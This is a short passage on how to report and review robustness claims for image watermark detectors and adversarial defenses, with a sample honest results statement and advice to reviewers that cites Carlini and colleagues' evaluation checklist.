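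A developer whose watermark had passed every test might write: "In a random sample of 300 press photographs, the detector found the watermark after every listed operation. At 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of such photographs would lose the watermark. We did not test rotation, regeneration or attacks designed for this watermark." The developer should give the false-positive rate and the list of operations beside these sentences, and state the exclusions in the abstract as well as the appendix.

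A reviewer can reasonably ask for a test of any ordinary operation that the claim covers, at a stated setting, with results for each item and for harmless inputs. The reviewer can also ask for working code and evidence that the test can detect a known failure. When a paper compares defenses, the reviewer can insist on figures that reflect later attacks. If a later attack cut an earlier defense's accuracy from 99% to 80%, Carlini and colleagues say that new papers should report 80%.

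Reviewers can ask for a narrower claim and then judge whether the remaining protection is useful. They shouldn't demand proof that no attack exists, or reject a paper because its defense fails under an operation that the paper openly excludes. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient", because an ineffective defense could satisfy every item and some of the strongest known defenses don't.
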